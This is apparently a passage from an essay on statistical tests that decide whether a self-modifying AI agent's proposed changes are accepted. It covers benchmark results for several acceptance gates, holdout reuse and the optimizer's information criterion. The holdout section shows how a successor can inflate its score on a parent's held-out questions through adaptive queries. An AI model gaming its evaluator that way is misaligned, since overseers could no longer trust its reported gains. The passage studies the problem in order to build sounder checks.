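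Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a less strict gate, called TRUST, on AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows. They ran 30 rounds of changes on three benchmarks with two language models. They compared TRUST with a greedy gate that accepts any higher validation score, with PACE, which limits false acceptances in each round separately, and with two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate. These are averages over the six settings:

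| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0.0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 |

Nearly half of the changes the greedy gate accepted were useless or harmful, yet it finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average and ahead of it in two settings. The benefit of testing was clearer in the size of setbacks, as the largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 points under the greedy gate and 0.05 under TRUST.

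The two gates with an overall error budget accepted only three changes in all the runs. The validation sets had 200 questions, which is too few for such a strict standard. By the simplest bound in Wu and colleagues' paper, a candidate would need a measured gain of about 17 points on a set that size to pass at a 5% error rate, and about 25 points if the 5% were split equally across 30 attempts.

TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it guarantees only that, in expectation, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower performance by 10 points or more. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much reusing validation questions inflates new candidates' scores.

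### How held-out data wear out

A held-out set stops being fresh once its results influence the next proposal. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes automated machine learning, in which programs choose models by repeatedly evaluating them on held-out data, as a constrained form of self-modification. Each evaluation gives the program a little information about that data.

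Suppose a parent holds 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can predict, so the true accuracy of any method is 50%. A successor submits 100 random lists of answers and learns the score of each. The best list will get about 54%, which is the ordinary optimizer's curse. The successor can score higher by reversing the answers in every list that scored below 50% and then answering each question by majority vote across the lists. The combined list will score about 60% on these questions but still only 50% on new ones. A correction for picking the best of 101 fixed lists would be too small, because the successor built the last list from the earlier scores.

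Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to slow this process by limiting what the successor learns. In one of their arguments, if all the previous answers fit in k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories. A test that misleads the parent with probability β when the proposal is fixed in advance therefore does so with probability at most 2ᵏβ when the proposal depends on the history. Ten exact scores could reveal far more than ten accept-or-reject answers, which allow only 1,024 histories and so raise a one-in-a-million risk to at most about one in a thousand.

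If the parent answers each failed proposal with only "rejected" and stops at the first acceptance, the successor learns nothing it can use to adapt. Only a rejection leads to another proposal, so the successor could have planned the whole sequence in advance. The parent therefore needs only the ordinary correction for the number of attempts.

Their reusable holdout, Thresholdout, gives slightly more detailed answers. The successor can use its training data freely but can access the held-out data only through the algorithm. The successor submits a quantity to average, such as a policy's score on each case. If the training and held-out averages are close, Thresholdout only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with calibrated random noise added.

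With n held-out cases drawn independently from the same distribution, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer accurately grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows no faster than n². A successor that searches hard for high training scores may quickly reach the limit on answers that reveal overfitting, since high scores are the most likely to be overfitted. The parent then needs new data. Public competition leaderboards have a similar problem, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm Blum and Hardt designed for them.

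TRUST handles reuse more crudely, by making candidates meet a higher standard on questions that earlier rounds may have used. In a test on one benchmark, 23% of accepted changes weren't improvements without this correction, compared with 0% under the strongest version. An intermediate strength gave the best final performance, but Gao and colleagues don't know how to determine the right strength from the data.

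The fresh cases for Wu and colleagues' image classifier were drawn at random from a fixed pool, and some images appeared in both attempts. New random draws give a valid test of accuracy on that pool. But a successor could in principle learn the pool's peculiarities, and the test would then correctly show an improvement that doesn't extend to other images.

### Estimating the bias without a split

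If the parent knows exactly how the successor chooses, it may be able to calculate the bias instead of setting data aside to measure it. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) does this for decisions that depend smoothly on the data, such as how to divide money among investments. The method generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models fitted to the same data.

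Suppose the successor has to choose a number x, and its loss is the squared distance between x and a future random quantity with variance 1. It chooses the average of ten past observations. Its expected average loss on those observations is 0.9, because x was fitted to them, but its expected loss on a new observation is 1.1. With n observations the bias is 2/n, so the successor can use all its data to choose x and then add 2/n, here 0.2, to the loss it reports.

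For harder problems, Iyengar and colleagues approximate the bias from how sensitive the decision is to each observation and how sensitive the cost is to the decision. The successor solves its optimization problem only once, whereas K-fold cross-validation solves K more versions of it. In a simulated portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate of the cost was too low and the estimate from five-fold cross-validation was too high. Their corrected estimate was close enough to the true cost to identify the best setting for the optimizer.

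Unlike a held-out test, the method needs the cost function and the decision rule. It also relies on a smooth approximation, which doesn't suit a choice from a short list because a tiny change in the data can change which option wins. So it is less useful for the ten-option example than for a successor that adjusts continuous quantities by a known rule.

### Making promises costly

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that follow the highest estimate they receive but penalize its source if the estimate turns out to be too high. The agent faces a long series of decisions. Each of several competing hypotheses recommends an option and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1.

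Each decision starts with an auction among hypotheses, and each hypothesis's wealth limits what it can promise. The agent takes the option recommended by the hypothesis that promises the most. That hypothesis pays the promised amount from its wealth and receives the actual reward. Suppose a hypothesis keeps promising 0.9 for a bet that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. It loses 0.4 per round on average, so a starting wealth of 2 lasts about five rounds. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 for an option with a guaranteed reward of 0.6 loses nothing.

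The auction is also subject to the winner's curse, so a hypothesis whose promises are unbiased but noisy loses money on the rounds it wins. To survive, it must promise less than its raw estimates. The agent therefore favors promises that are accurate *given that they win*, which is the kind of accuracy a parent needs.

The agent must satisfy two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may keep rejecting it only if the total losses from those tests keep growing. To keep the tests going, each hypothesis receives a small allowance of new wealth each round. The allowance shrinks toward zero, but its total over time is unlimited.

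These conditions also help when one option guarantees a given reward and the agent can easily identify that option. In the long run, the agent will then get at least that much on average, even when nobody can calculate the other options' values.

Oesterheld and colleagues make no claim about how well such an agent does on any particular decision. It may believe an absurd promise and recover the loss only over many later rounds. The agent also considers only the reward from the current decision, not that decision's effect on later ones. A parent would have to be able to withstand the bad experiments through which it learns whom to believe.

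### What cannot be held out

Some proposals can't be tried in advance. If the parent can launch a programme only once, or if a mistake would prevent it from acting again, it can't collect a second sample of results. The parent can still hold out evidence about parts of the plan, such as the reliability of a component, but then it needs a model to predict from that evidence how the whole plan will perform.

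An outcome can also arrive too late to inform the decision. A parent that must decide this week can't wait ten years to see how a policy turns out. It can test a short-term measure instead, as the developers of the mental-health chatbot did when they counted users who came back the next day. A fresh sample gives a more accurate estimate of that measure, but it doesn't show how closely the measure tracks what the parent wants in the long run.

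Splitting the data also doesn't remove errors that both samples share. If the successor interprets both halves with the same overoptimistic world model, the held-out estimate will also be too high. The same happens if conditions change after the parent collects its data. Thomas and colleagues' guarantees depend on the environment staying the same, and are only approximate if it doesn't. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) repeats the cycle of proposing and testing and tries to predict future performance, but this requires assumptions about how the environment changes.

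Test data aren't fresh if the successor has already seen them, or near copies of them, in earlier training, even if nobody gave them to it for this decision. Wu and colleagues screened their images for duplicates before dividing them up, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove they found every near match. A parent that can't establish what its successor has seen would do better to collect the test data after the successor has committed to its choice.
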